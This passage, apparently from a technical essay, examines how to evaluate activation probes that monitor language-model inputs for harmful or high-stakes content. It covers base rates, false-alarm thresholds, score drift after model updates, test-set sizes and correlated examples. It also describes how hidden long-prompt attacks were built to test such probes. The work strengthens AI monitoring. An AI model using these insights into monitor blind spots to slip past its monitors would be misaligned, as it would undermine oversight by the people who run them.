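AUROC does not depend on π, so it does not reveal this problem. For two Gaussian classes with equal spread, a detection rate of 90% at 0.1% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of 0.999. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% at the same detection rate for half the alarms to be correct.

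Published probes are often much further from this target. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, despite its high AUROC. The best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

A monitor can still be useful if its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose a stronger classifier reviews the 1,090 alarms from the first example, keeps 90% of the correct ones and rejects 99% of the false ones. This leaves 81 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 89% are correct. This assumes that the second check does not tend to fail on the same inputs as the first. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the 8% of inputs with the most uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language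 model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### Training with very few positive examples

Developers also have few positive training examples when the event they want to detect is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included 1,750 negative examples for probes that detect spam emails, or 340 for probes that detect dishonest answers.

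The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the improvement almost disappeared. Spam detectors trained on emails showed little or no improvement from the extra negatives when tested on text messages.

Generating one synthetic positive for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many positives reduced performance, probably because the probes learned the generating model's style.

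These results show that a probe trained on only a few positives can rank examples well, but they don't show that it would work as a monitor for rare events. Tyagi and Heimersheim used test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one input in 10,000 were positive, only about 1% of alarms at that rate would be correct, even if the probe caught every positive.

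### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

A low false-alarm rate depends on the extreme end of the score distribution, so small shifts in the scores can change it a lot. For Gaussian scores, a threshold with 0.1% false alarms lies 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If a model update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate at that threshold rises to 0.48%, almost five times as high. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the examples hasn't changed.

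*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this pattern for real model updates. With a fixed probe and threshold, the false-alarm rate changed while the AUROC stayed nearly the same, so checking the AUROC missed most of the failures. Estimating the false-alarm rate from a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most damaging updates and required no new labels for harmful inputs.

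Differences between kinds of input can cause the same failure. McKenzie and colleagues and Checkervarty calculated AUROC separately for each test set and averaged the results. A probe can do well on this measure even if it gives medical records higher scores than chatbot conversations regardless of the stakes, so that no single threshold works for both. Developers therefore need to measure error rates on every important kind of input, at the threshold they intend to use.

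### How many test examples a claim needs

Training a probe may take only a few dozen examples, but showing that it rarely raises false alarms takes thousands. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1%, this probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995. A probe that raises no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless inputs therefore has a rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, showing that the rate is below f with this confidence takes about 3/f harmless inputs and no false alarms.

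A probe's actual false-alarm rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing this test. A probe with an actual rate of 0.02% has only a 55% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 inputs. If it raises one, the developer needs about 4,700 inputs in total to support the same claim.

Measuring a probe's detection rate requires harmful test examples, which are harder to find than harmless ones. If a probe catches 90 out of 100 harmful examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. With 1,000 harmful examples, the interval shrinks to about ±2 points.

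Finding rare harmful inputs by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 takes about a million labelled inputs. Labelling only the inputs that the probe flags takes much less work, but it leaves out every harmful input that the probe missed. Developers therefore usually write or collect harmful test examples separately, and the measured detection rate applies to real attacks only if the test examples are similar to them.

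In the Gemini tests, the attention probe trained without long prompts raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts, which supports a true rate below about 0.4%. Kramár and colleagues apparently used only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations about security, since the false-alarm rates they report for these are all multiples of 1/61. The sliding-window probe's rate of 11.5% would then mean seven false alarms, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

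A large test set can also contain very few examples of an important kind. If 1% of harmless traffic consists of security questions, a random sample of 3,000 harmless inputs includes only about 30 of them. Even if the probe flags none of the 30, its false-alarm rate on security questions could still be almost 10%.

### Why related test examples count for less

These calculations assume that the test examples are independent, but a probe that wrongly flags one message in a conversation will probably flag similar messages in the same conversation. The earlier correction for related training examples, n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), also applies to test examples. Suppose 3,000 harmless messages come from 150 conversations of k = 20 messages each, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 within each conversation. They are equivalent to only about 286 independent messages, so zero false alarms support a false-alarm rate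 below roughly 1%, not 0.1%.

Developers often create examples by varying a few originals. Kramár and colleagues built their long attacks by placing harmful requests at the beginning of a long prompt, at the end, or just before the last block of code. The reported miss rates for most of the probes are consistent with a test set of 231 such prompts. If each request appeared in all three positions, the set would contain only 77 different requests.

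Related examples cause a different problem when they appear in both the training and test data. Of the 2,147 long attacks that Kramár and colleagues generated, 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. They excluded these from the test because a probe could have recognised the request itself. A random split of the same prompts would have left many of these requests in both sets and made the probe look better at handling new attacks than it was. To prevent this, developers should group examples that share a source, template or original request and assign each whole group to either training or testing.
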